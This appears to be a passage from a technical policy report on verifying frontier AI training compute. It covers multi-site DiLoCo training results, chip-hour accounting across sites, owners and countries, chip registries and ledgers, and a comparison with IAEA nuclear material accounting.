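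The most negative result comes from Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They trained a chatbot with about 550 million parameters using eight learners that exchanged updates every 100 steps, then put it through the usual later training on dialogues and tasks. The finished model scored 24.7% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the conventionally trained version scored 33.0%. Switching to ordinary training for the later stages didn't help. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had irreversibly damaged the model's internal representations.

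That conclusion seems too general. Acker and colleagues' DiLoCo model had a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same size and with the same number of learners. The two experiments used different text, but their results differ enough to suggest that the training settings also contributed. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team later gave 5-billion-parameter models the same kind of later training and found no collapse. Its DiLoCo model did worse than the ordinary one on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) and better on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). Acker and colleagues still show that a badly run DiLoCo project can waste far more compute than the table suggests.

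Before this later training, the 5-billion-parameter models had each processed a trillion tokens. Ordinary training averaged 70.1% on text tests and 58.7% on image tests, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 69.8% and 58.8%. The team considers the two methods equally good, but test scores are an imprecise measure of distribution loss. Increasing a 2-billion-parameter model's ordinary training from 260 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens raised its text average by only 2.7 points. If the larger model improves at a similar rate, the 0.3-point gap on text tests is equivalent to training on about 20% more tokens, so methods with nearly equal scores could still differ by a distribution loss of that size.

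The team also tested sixteen learners on a 2-billion-parameter model. The text average was about the same as with eight, but the image average fell from 37.6% to 33.6%. The team expects larger models and more tokens to reduce the difference.

All these tests were far below frontier scale. The largest run by Charles and colleagues used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the base example's compute. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team's trillion-token run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/3,000. Covenant-72B was larger, but nobody trained the same model conventionally for comparison. A verifier could reasonably assume a distribution loss of 0–25% for a well-tuned frontier run with up to eight learners, but this is an extrapolation.

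### Chip time lost to failures

Splitting a run among several learners can also save chip time, because a failure then stops only one learner. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team measures this by goodput, the share of available chip time that goes into useful training steps.

In the team's simulation, each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, a failure then occurs somewhere about every 13 seconds. The comparison is with "elastic" ordinary training, in which all the chips form one learner that pauses after a failure and continues without the affected group of chips. The simulated goodput was:

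| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (elastic) | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

With 2.4 million chips, sixteen learners would get more than twice as much useful work from the same chip-hours as a single learner. That gain would far outweigh a 25% loss from distribution.

But the benefit doesn't depend on distance, since all sixteen learners could be in the same building. It is also much smaller for smaller runs. The team's rule of thumb is that a system with M learners has the same goodput as a single learner with 1/M as many chips. In the simulation, four learners sharing 150,000 chips reached 96% goodput, so one learner with 37,500 chips should do about as well. Splitting a run the size of the base example could therefore save only about 4% of the chip time.

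The failure rate is an assumption, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. Goodput also measures chip time rather than arithmetic. A chip that waits for repairs lowers goodput without adding to performed compute, while a chip that works on an update the synchroniser later ignores adds to performed compute without lowering goodput. Utilisation, as compute accounting defines it, already includes time spent waiting, so a verifier who uses a measured utilisation for the whole run should not also correct for goodput.

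### Which way the estimates err

A verifier who has the weights can count the parameters exactly, but the weights contain no record of the number of training tokens. The verifier has to rely on the developer's records for that number or estimate the compute from how good the model is.

If the verifier has a reliable count of merged tokens, the formula gives the merged compute and leaves out only the lost work. In the base example, with one token in twenty lost, the verifier would infer 32,500 chips when the run needed 34,200.

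A verifier can estimate equivalent compute from a model's quality by comparing its loss or test scores with those of single-site models whose training compute is known. If the base example had a distribution loss of 25%, its model would perform like one from a single-site run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier would infer 26,000 chips, although the merged compute alone required 32,500 and the lost work brings the total to 34,200. A party could then declare 26,000 chips and hide the other 8,200, and its declaration would still match the verifier's estimate.

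Both errors make the inferred compute too low. They would not cause a false alarm about an honest party, but they would give a dishonest one more room to hide chips. Neither error reduces the number of chips a multi-site run needs, so the full-speed minimum of about 13,000 chips for the base example still holds if the verifier counts the chips at all the sites.

Estimating compute from a model's quality can also give too high a figure. With two learners and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo matched an ordinary run that used 4% more compute. Better training data can have a much larger effect. Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, so a verifier who assumed it used as much compute as LLaMA-2-70B would have overestimated by about 75%, even if the multi-owner run did have a distribution loss. Estimates from quality are too uncertain to support an accusation, but they can show that a declared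 token count is implausible.

### Whether the weights show that a run was multi-site

There appears to be no published method for telling from a finished model's weights whether it was trained at several sites. The closest work is on privacy in federated learning, the approach DiLoCo builds on. In that work, attackers try to reconstruct each participant's data from the weights that participant sends to a server.

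*Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) describes such an attack. The server knows the weights before and after a participant's T training steps, as well as the learning rate η. It estimates the average gradient:

average gradient ≈ (weights before − weights after) ÷ (T × η)

The attack then searches for data that would have produced a gradient in the same direction. The approximation gets worse as the number of steps grows, because the gradient changes from step to step. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023) improves the approximation by computing the gradient on a model partway between the two sets of weights.

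Both attacks need the weights from before and after a participant's local training. A finished model provides only the weights from the end of the last round, after the outer optimiser has combined all the learners' updates. The attacks would be more relevant to a verifier who had the updates the sites exchanged, but those updates would already show that the run had several learners.

Better methods are unlikely to reveal from a model's weights whether it was trained at one site or several. With ordinary data-parallel training, location changes the weights only by tiny rounding errors. DiLoCo might leave recognisable patterns in the weights, but these would be evidence only of the training method, because a developer can also run DiLoCo in one building. Google did so with eight learners, for comparison with its run across four regions.

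Replaying the log of a Decoupled DiLoCo run reproduces every bit of the final weights, whatever the hardware conditions. A developer could train a model across four regions, then replay the log with all the learners at one site and get identical weights, so no test of the weights could show which run produced them. A verifier needs evidence from the chips, the network or the developer's records to find out where the training took place.

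### What counts as one run

Adding up the chips used in "one run" only works if it is clear where the run begins and ends. This is clear in ordinary DiLoCo, because all the learners start from the same parameters and exchange updates until the model is finished. Other ways of dividing the work are harder to classify.

#### Models trained apart and merged

Several groups can train copies of a model separately and average their parameters at the end. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team distinguishes its own method, which merges part of the model at almost every step, from most research on merging, which concerns models that have trained apart for many steps, often on different kinds of data. But the difference is one of degree, since DiLoCo with a single exchange at the end amounts to averaging separately trained copies.

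It therefore makes sense to count separate training runs as one if the resulting models are merged. Otherwise, two companies could avoid a compute limit by waiting until the end to combine their work. But the verifier should count shared work only once. Suppose two companies start from the same partly trained model, which took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and each uses another 10^25 FLOP to train its own copy before they merge the copies. The merged model took 10^26 FLOP. Adding up the 9 × 10^25 FLOP behind each copy would give 1.8 × 10^26, because it would count the starting model twice.

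Estimating a model's compute from its quality would be especially misleading here. Copies that have drifted far apart may merge badly, so a model could have high merged compute and still perform poorly.

#### Experts trained apart and combined

Developers can also train different parts of a model at different sites. Charles and colleagues mention low-communication methods for dividing a model into experts, which are parts that specialise in different inputs. A small program called a router then sends each token to an expert.

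Suppose ten sites each train an expert with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens. Each expert takes about 10^24 FLOP, so the ten take about 10^25. The combined model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, but each token passed through only one expert. A verifier who estimated compute from the total parameters and total tokens would get 10^26 FLOP, ten times too much, while one who used a single expert's size and token count would get 10^24, ten times too little. A verifier can tell from the weights that the model has ten experts, but not how the training tokens were divided among them.

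The chips that trained the experts all contributed to the final weights, so compute accounting should include them. But the result may not deserve the same treatment as a model trained jointly with 10^25 FLOP. If the router just sends each question to one of ten separate models, the system may be hardly more capable than its best expert. The case for calling the whole project one run is much stronger if the developer then trains the experts together.

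#### Reinforcement learning with answers from other sites

In reinforcement learning, some sites can generate answers while another site uses them to update the model. The generating sites receive new versions of the weights and send back text instead of updates, so they are not learners. The formula for merged compute leaves out their work.

Generating answers for training can take most of a run's compute. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of four to one, a run with 10^25 FLOP of updates would need another 4 × 10^25 for the answers, and a verifier who counted only the updates would miss 80% of the total. If the ratio is measured in FLOP, it implies about twelve generated tokens for every token used in training, because generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. Some answers may never be used, and a verifier can't tell from the finished model how many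 were generated.

The chips that generate the answers should count towards the run, because the training can't continue without a steady supply of answers from recent versions of the model. A verifier should list these chips' compute as a separate item within the performed compute. Chips that generated text for a different model years earlier should not count, even if that text is useful as training data, because they were not working on this run.

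#### Further training of another developer's weights

A developer can also continue training a model that someone else has released. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and company B trains it further with 10^25 FLOP. The final model took 10^26 FLOP in total to train. If the verifier assumes that company B's chips did all of this training, it will conclude that B is hiding nine tenths of its chips.

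This case is better counted as two runs, because the companies didn't coordinate and A may not know what B did with the weights. The relevant total is still 10^26 FLOP for a rule about how powerful a model may be, but a verifier comparing that total with B's declared stock should first subtract the compute of the original model.

The weights are more helpful here than in the search for multi-site runs. Fairly short further training usually changes the parameters only slightly, so the verifier can compare the new model with the published one to check that B started from it. A close match would support B's account but would not show how many tokens B had used. Long further training could make the resemblance much harder to detect.

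An estimate of B's compute based on its model's quality could also be too low if A's original run had a high distribution loss, because B's model might inherit some of the resulting weakness. In the experiment by Acker and colleagues, a model trained first with DiLoCo stayed weak even after ordinary training in the later stages.

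## Adding up the chips of one owner across sites

A verifier can avoid the false alarms of the site-by-site comparison by adding up the chips a company declared at all its sites. Baker and colleagues already count thousands of advanced chips in many locations as one large cluster if a single entity controls them.

### The formula and the procedure

For every group of identical chips at a site, the verifier multiplies four numbers. The capacity of the declared stock is the sum over all groups:

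capacity = Σ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time available)

The declared chips could have trained the model if:

capacity ≥ inferred compute + distribution loss + lost work

The verifier adds both of the last two terms only if it infers the compute from the model's quality. An estimate from parameters and merged tokens already includes the distribution loss, so adding that loss again would make an honest party appear to have too few chips.

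The procedure has six steps:

1. Establish when the run started and ended. A party that is short of chips has a reason to exaggerate the length of the run.
2. List the chips at every site by type, with the dates on which they were available. Leave out any time they spent in transit, under repair or working for customers.
3. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents. The peak speeds must refer to the same number format, because an H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in the base example.
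4. Multiply each group by the hours it was available during the run, and add up the chip-hours.
5. Multiply the chip-hours by the useful work one chip does in an hour. For an H100 at 40% utilisation, this is about 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP. If utilisation differs between sites, do this for each site before adding.
6. Compare the result with the compute the run needed, then repeat the comparison at a higher utilisation.

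The last step matters because a verifier rarely knows the utilisation exactly. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90% for different kinds of AI work, and say training commonly reaches about 50%. The base example needs 32,500 chips at 40% utilisation, 26,000 at 50% and 13,000 at 100%. If a party declares 30,000 chips, the verifier should ask about its utilisation. If it declares 20,000, it has to explain why its utilisation was unusually high. No level of utilisation can explain a declaration below 13,000 unless the party used 8-bit arithmetic, which could lower the minimum to 6,500.

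### A company with three sites

The company in this example declares three sites with 12,000 H100s each and trains the 10^26 FLOP model across them in 90 days. The table shows its capacity as the number of H100s that could do the same work if they were available for all 90 days. The last column shows the minimum utilisation at which the declared chips could complete the training run in that time.

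| Chips in the sum | Capacity | Needed at 40% | Result at 40% | Utilisation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site alone | 12,000 | 32,500 | Fails | 108% |
| All three sites | 36,000 | 32,500 | Passes | 36% |
| All three, a tenth of the compute lost to distribution | 36,000 | 36,100 | Fails | 40.1% |
| All three, third site opened on day 45 | 30,000 | 32,500 | Fails | 43% |
| All three, third site has A100s | 27,800 | 32,500 | Fails | 47% |

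Each site alone is too small even at full speed, but together the sites pass with 3,500 chips to spare.

That margin disappears if a tenth of the compute goes to distribution loss, which seems plausible for a run with a few learners. The run then needs 32,500 ÷ 0.9, or about 36,100 chips. The company is about 100 chips short, but a sensible verifier would treat this as a match because the gap is only 0.3% of the total and much smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation.

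The opening date makes a bigger difference. A site that opens on day 45 is available for half the run, so its 12,000 chips count as 6,000. The company would pass at 40% utilisation only if the site had opened by about day 26. A declaration that listed only the chips present at the end of the quarter would show 36,000 and hide the problem. Chip type also changes the count. An A100 has just under a third of an H100's peak speed, so 12,000 A100s count as about 3,800 H100s.

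No failure of the combined sites would justify an accusation, since NVIDIA reached 49% utilisation in its two-site test. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous findings first ask for clarification, then investigate the relevant facilities more closely, and only then demand more intrusive checks. They reserve a forced pause of the chips for extreme cases. Here, the company might settle the matter by showing its utilisation logs.

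### Why a large owner almost always passes

The sum becomes less informative as the owner gets bigger. An owner with a million H100s has 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the base example takes 70 million of them, or about 3%. The declared stock is large enough to train 30 such models, so it would be enough to account for one even if the owner had trained it on 32,500 undeclared chips. At 40% utilisation, a single model would have to take more than about 3 × 10^27 FLOP before the declared total could count as evidence of hidden chips.

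The three-site company, by contrast, spends 90% of its chip-hours on the run. If it had trained the model on hidden chips instead, it would need a believable explanation of what nearly all its declared chips did for three months.

Going back to the single-site test wouldn't help with the large owner. If the million chips were at 100 sites of 10,000 each, every site would fail the test, whether the owner had trained the model on declared chips or hidden ones.

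The verifier can make the comparison more informative by ruling out chips that didn't take part. If the owner can show that only three sites with 12,000 chips each could exchange enough data during the run, for example because a cap limited traffic at the others, the comparison is again between 36,000 chips and 32,500. To find out what the other 964,000 chips were doing, the verifier still needs a reliable list of the chips and a record of how the owner used them.

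### Chip registries

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that would store each advanced chip's serial number, ownership history, location and declared purpose from the time it is made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers such a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical identifier to each chip during production. They think it would be very hard to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" that are close to the state of the art.

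The main benefit for adding up sites is that the verifier won't count a chip twice when it moves. Suppose a company owns only 24,000 H100s and moves 12,000 of them from its second site to its third on day 45. If each site reports all the chips it held during the quarter, the reports add up to 36,000, and the company appears able to have trained the model. But 24,000 chips could have delivered only about 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

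With serial numbers and dates, the verifier can see that the same 12,000 chips appear in both reports and assign each chip to one site on any given day. If the move took ten days, those chips were available for 80 days instead of 90, and the company's capacity falls to about 22,700 chips.

Sales can cause the same error if buyer and seller both report a chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible if someone diverts a chip to a forbidden use, which would give sellers a reason to record sales promptly. A company could also remove working chips from the registry by reporting them as broken, then move them to a hidden site, so *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for officials to verify that owners really take such chips out of service.

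*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits of the registry would probably be enough, because a frontier run needs so many chips. The million-chip example supports this. If the owner had moved 32,500 registered chips to a hidden site, an inspector who looked for 70 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, even though the total would not reveal the diversion.

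The owner must not be able to bring chips back before the inspector arrives. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tamper-evident cameras in data centres to confirm that chips stay where they are. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls on governments to require that new chips work only if they prove their location, since a tracker that the owner can switch off is weak evidence of where a chip is. Neither measure would reveal older chips that were never registered.

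### Records of use at each site

A registry shows where the chips were, but they could have been training a secret model there. The verifier therefore needs a ledger for each site that assigns every chip-hour to one task. Added up across sites, the ledger of the million-chip owner might look like this:

| Use over 90 days | Chip-hours (millions) | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' queries | 1,400 | Rerunning a sample of the queries |
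| Training other declared models | 500 | Rerunning a sample of training steps |
| Training the 10^26 FLOP model at three sites | 70 | Matching logs and checkpoints |
| Idle or under repair | 170 | Power meters |
| Unexplained | 20 | None |
| **Total** | **2,160** | **Registry** |

A second run of the same size would take at least 28 million chip-hours, even at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic. If the other entries are accurate, the 20 million unexplained chip-hours are too few for a hidden run of that size. The declared total alone would have left room for about 30 such runs.

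The ledger works only if each chip-hour appears in it once. If an owner could record the same 70 million chip-hours as both training and answering queries, it could use another 70 million for a secret run. The ledger also discourages owners from exaggerating their stock. An owner could declare chips that don't exist to help explain a model it had trained on hidden chips, but it would then have to invent work for the nonexistent chips.

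If the owner used ordinary DiLoCo for the run at three sites, the sites have identical parameters after every exchange. Each site can then save a copy of the parameters (a checkpoint) and give the verifier a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly change if any parameter changed. The hashes from all three sites should match. If the third site's hashes never match the others, its chip-hours don't belong to this run.

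The amount of work should also match. If the three sites contributed equally, each processed about 5.6 trillion tokens, which takes 23.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A site with 12,000 H100s has 25.9 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If it had recorded twice as many tokens, it would have needed about 72% utilisation, and the verifier should ask where the extra work came from.

Matching records can still be misleading. An owner could train on hidden chips and label their updates as the work of a declared site, while the declared chips do something else. The logs and checkpoints would be consistent because the training really happened. To detect this, the verifier needs measurements taken from the declared chips while they run.

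Hardware could produce some of these records automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that monitor AI chips and attach to every intermediate result a receipt that records how much computation went into it. Tracing the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from would give the model's total compute.

The paper mentions that the receipts need detailed tracking to avoid double-counting, and with DiLoCo the error could be large. Suppose two learners each add one unit of compute per round. After the first round, the shared model has taken 2 units to train. In the second round, both learners start from this model and add one unit, so each has a receipt for 3. Adding the receipts gives 6 units, although the true total is 4. If the software repeats this mistake every round, it will report 2,046 units after ten rounds instead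 of 20. The receipts must show where each unit came from so that the software counts the shared history only once.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to prove which chips trained a model, and for how long, as an unsolved problem. It also warns that some solutions could allow far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips, and suggests designs in which owners send data only for voluntary verification. Such designs would limit abuse, but an owner with something to hide could decline to take part.

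Employees are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff could privately check their employer's declarations, including how it divided its chips between projects. Engineers who worked on a project would probably notice if the ledger listed ten times too many chip-hours for it. Hiding a large run across several sites may also involve more people, although the company could tell each of them very little.

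### Comparing chip time with declared work

Baker and colleagues explain how a verifier could check whether such a ledger adds up. The verifier first confirms that the declared work took place, then compares the chip time it should have taken with the total. Their method uses sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters on each server, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chips' own electronics. The main difficulty is working out from these measurements how much arithmetic a chip has done. There is no simple way to do this, but Baker and colleagues describe three approaches.

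One approach is to count the hours during which the chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the three-site company runs its chips at 40% utilisation and its meters show 70 million active chip-hours, but the verifier assumes 50% utilisation. The declared 10^26 FLOP would then account for only 56 million chip-hours. At the assumed utilisation, the other 14 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 40% would avoid this false alarm, but a company that secretly reached 50% could then hide a run of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest helping companies reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation.

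The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who allows for no repetition would find a third of the operations unexplained, but allowing for this much would let an operator that avoids repetition hide another 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

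Power use also depends on the type of work, the temperature and the condition of the chips. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw its training speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day. For the owner of a million chips, a measurement error of that size equals the output of 10,000 to 20,000 chips, up to about 60% of the number needed in the base example.

Finally, the verifier could check whether power use and data traffic match the pattern expected for the declared work. This could reveal that a site was training when its operator claimed it was answering queries. It could also support the first approach, since a new technique that made the chips more efficient might change the pattern. But an operator might be able to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how well this would work.

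Owners with different chips at different sites have another way to cheat. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers, which also applies to sites. Suppose that in a day site A can do 100 units of training or 200 of answering queries, while site B can do 200 of training or 100 of answering queries. The owner declares 100 units of training at A and 100 of answering queries at B, but actually trains at B and answers queries at A. This completes all the declared work with half of each site's capacity left free for undeclared work. If the verifier knows only that both sites were busy, the declaration looks complete. Baker and colleagues would require owners to assign each type of work roughly to the chips that do it best. Checking the type of work at each site would also expose the swap.

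Measuring many sites separately reduces only the errors that are independent between sites. If ten equal sites each have an independent error of 3%, the errors partly cancel, and the total is off by about 1%. If the verifier assumes the wrong utilisation for all ten, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium, with a timescale of less than a year. That seems optimistic for very large owners. To rule out a hidden run like the base example at full speed, the verifier would have to account for all but about 1.3% of the million-chip owner's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues still list modelling utilisation and making suitable sensors among the open problems. Meters inside the chips could count clock cycles directly, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible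 AI Development* (2025) proposes, but the verifier would then have to trust the chips.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors face a similar accounting problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency describes its solution in a glossary of its safeguards. The IAEA (2022) divides nuclear operations into material balance areas, in which it can determine how much material is present and how much enters or leaves. At the end of each period, it calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

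MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount at the beginning, X is the amount added, Y is the amount removed, and PE is the amount the operator finds at the end. The first three terms give the amount that should be there.

The formula for material unaccounted for (MUF) works well for counting chips. If a site starts the quarter with 12,000 chips, receives 500 and ships 300, it should have 12,200 at the end. If an inspector finds 12,150, then 50 are missing. For nuclear material in separate, intact items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a MUF of zero and investigates any other result. A verifier can apply the same standard to chips with serial numbers.

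Some difference is normal for bulk materials such as powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise. The IAEA therefore compares the MUF with its expected uncertainty. The typical standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. An owner's total of unexplained chip-hours is more like a bulk measurement than a count of items, and even 1% would be too imprecise for the owner of a million chips. The standard deviation would be 21.6 million chip-hours per quarter, so an honest owner would appear to be missing 28 million or more in about one of every ten quarters.

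Under the nuclear rules, the IAEA may combine material balance areas at distinct sites into one if this is consistent with its verification requirements. But the size of an area should depend on how accurately the IAEA can balance its accounts, since a small percentage error in a very large area can hide a significant amount of material. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes accounts for each balance area, each facility and the state.

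Compute accounting should likewise keep a separate account for each site, even though the comparison with a model uses the total across sites. Small discrepancies at every site can add up to enough compute for a large run. It would also be useful to add up unexplained chip-hours over successive periods, as the IAEA does with MUF. If the million-chip owner leaves 1% of its chip-hours unexplained every quarter, the total after a year is 86 million chip-hours, more than enough for the base example if the run is spread over the year.

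Balanced accounts at declared facilities were not enough for nuclear inspections. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states, the IAEA began in the 1990s to consider each state's nuclear programme as a whole. It now compares the state's declarations with its own inspection results and other information, such as trade records, scientific publications and satellite images. A verifier could do the same for an owner of AI chips by comparing its registry entries with its chip purchases, electricity use and published models. An unexplained purchase could reveal hidden chips even if the ledger of every declared site balances.

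The comparison with nuclear material fails when the verifier counts chip-hours instead of chips. Nuclear material can still be measured at the end of the period unless someone has moved it or a nuclear reaction has changed it. A chip-hour can't be measured afterward, because it passes whether or not the chip is used, and use leaves no residue on the chip. If 32,500 declared chips train a secret model for 90 days and then return to normal work, a verifier who counts every chip at the end of the quarter will find them all in place. Because chip-hours have no ending physical inventory (PE), the verifier can only subtract the declared uses from the time available.

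The nearest nuclear equivalent is the fuel a reactor uses up. The IAEA can use the operator's records of the reactor's heat output to calculate how much material was lost and how much plutonium was created. The spent fuel also remains for inspectors to measure. Training leaves behind a model and checkpoints, but a verifier can examine and partly reproduce them only if the owner hands them over.

A verifier can't remeasure last quarter's chip-hours the way the IAEA can have an operator remeasure nuclear material when the accounts don't add up. The meters therefore have to run throughout the quarter at every declared site, and any gap in their records counts as unexplained time.

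## Adding up chips across owners and countries

Even with a complete record of every owner's chips, it is unclear whether a rented chip should be counted under its owner or the company using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both leading developers owned very little of this hardware and rented the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

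### Four ways to attribute a chip

A verifier could attribute a chip to its legal owner, to its operator (the company responsible for the data centre), to the state where it stands, or to the developer whose training run it served. Suppose a developer trains the 10^26 FLOP model of the base example in 90 days, using 36,000 H100s from three sources:

- It owns and operates 12,000 in its home country.
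- It rents 12,000 from a cloud company in a second country. The cloud company operates these chips, but an investment fund owns them.
- A partner company in a third country contributes 12,000 of its own.

The run needs 32,500 chips at 40% utilisation. Only one of the four rules gives the developer enough.

| Chips go to | Resulting totals | Enough for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Developer 12,000, fund 12,000, partner 12,000 | No |
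| Operator | Developer 12,000, cloud company 12,000, partner 12,000 | No |
| State | 12,000 in each of three states | No |
| Developer served | Developer 36,000 | Yes |

Counting only the chips that the developer legally owns raises a false alarm, because those 12,000 chips would have had to run at 108% of their peak speed. Legal ownership can also be hard to establish. Epoch AI, which tracks who owns the world's AI chips, assigns owners informally, without strict legal criteria. It notes that some of xAI's data centres are jointly owned and that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will be too, often through a company set up to hold that one asset. An investment fund that co-owns a data centre in this way may know nothing about what its chips compute.

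Counting by operator produces the same false alarm. But the operator is the best party to register the chips, because it can let an inspector into the building and usually has the usage records.

A treaty would most naturally count chips toward the state where they are located, since states sign treaties and can admit inspectors. This would give the right total if all three groups of chips were in one country. But American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent chips outside China, so a state could have few chips on its territory while its developers train large models elsewhere.

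Only the developer's total can be compared with the model. But the developer may never have seen the chips it rented, and it could claim chips it didn't use. Two developers can also rent the same chip in different months, so the verifier has to attribute chip-hours instead of whole chips. It therefore makes sense to combine two of the rules, so that operators register the chips and the verifier credits the chip-hours to the developers that used them.

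### Matching chip-hours supplied and received

Using two rules risks counting the same chips twice. If the developer declares both its own chips and the rented ones, it reports 24,000. The cloud company also reports the 12,000 it rents out, and the partner reports 12,000. The declarations total 48,000 chips, although only 36,000 exist.

At 40% utilisation, the 48,000 declared H100s could supply about 1.48 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but the 36,000 real ones could supply only 1.11 × 10^26. A developer could add 12,000 undeclared chips and train a model that needs the larger amount of compute, and the declarations would still seem to account for the run.

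Across the industry, the same mistake could make the total almost 3 million H100-equivalents too high if OpenAI, Anthropic and their cloud providers all declared the same rented chips. That many chips would be enough for about 90 runs like the base example at once.

A remedy is to borrow double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transfer appears in two accounts. The provider declares the chip-hours it supplied, the developer declares the chip-hours it received, and the verifier checks that the two entries match. For each party:

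chip-hours used = own chip-hours + received − supplied

In the example, each group of 12,000 chips provides 25.9 million chip-hours in 90 days. The accounts, in millions of chip-hours, are as follows:

| Party | Own | Received | Supplied | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 25.9 | 51.8 | 0 | 77.8 |
| Cloud company | 25.9 | 0 | 25.9 | 0 |
| Partner | 25.9 | 0 | 25.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **77.8** | **51.8** | **51.8** | **77.8** |

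"Own" here means chips that the party registered as their operator, so the investment fund needs no account. The amounts received and supplied cancel out in the total. The 77.8 million chip-hours used cover the 70 million the model needs.

The formula also works for resellers. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft obtains some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI and rents it to its own customers. A reseller records these chip-hours as both received and supplied, so they add nothing to its own use. Without this rule, the smaller cloud company, Microsoft and the customer could each claim the same chip.

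Suppose the developer declares 25.9 million chip-hours from the cloud company, but the cloud company declares supplying only 20 million. The difference is equivalent to about 2,700 H100s running for 90 days. It may be an honest difference in counting, because a customer might count all the hours it reserved and a provider only those in which the chips were working. The rules should therefore define a supplied hour as one in which nobody else could use the chip, whether or not the chip was busy.

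Both parties also have to use the same method to convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic and uses the 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode. If such a chip has half the 16-bit speed of an H100, it counts as a quarter of an H100 by Epoch AI's method and as half of one by the 16-bit method used in the base example. A party with 12,000 of these chips would report 3,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method and 6,000 by the 16-bit method.

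Much of the information already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records and related data from cloud companies as deployable today, because the companies log chip-hours, chip types and network use for commercial reasons. But each provider has records only of its own customers, and there are no cloud bills for chips that a developer owns. The partner in the example may not have billed the developer either, so their contract would have to require a joint log of the chip-hours the partner contributed.

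Matching exposes a party that lies alone, but a provider and a developer could agree on the same false numbers. The registry limits how much they can exaggerate, because the provider can't supply more chip-hours than its registered chips had. If they both leave out a real transfer, the provider has to assign those chip-hours to some other use, which the meters at its site may contradict. If the provider's chips are also unregistered, matching doesn't help.

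### Entries from different countries

In the three-owner example, the two entries for the rented chips come from companies in different countries. Both governments have to require the declarations, and one verifier has to receive both. The entries also need a common identifier for each customer and run, or the verifier can't tell which ones belong together.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies report large training jobs to a central body under customer identifiers instead of legal names. They consider this technically easy and think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate their laws. Until that happens, cloud companies could exchange information voluntarily. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise argues that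 effective compute governance has to be international because the AI industry is global.

The 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, is a partial precedent. It required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which would have helped with the provider's half of a cross-border entry, but it created no matching duty for developers abroad.

For an agreement between states, the verifier can use the same formula to keep national accounts. A state's developers use the chip-hours available at home, plus those they rent abroad, minus those that foreign developers rent from domestic providers. These accounts depend on other countries' reports as much as trade statistics do.

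#### When one state is outside the agreement

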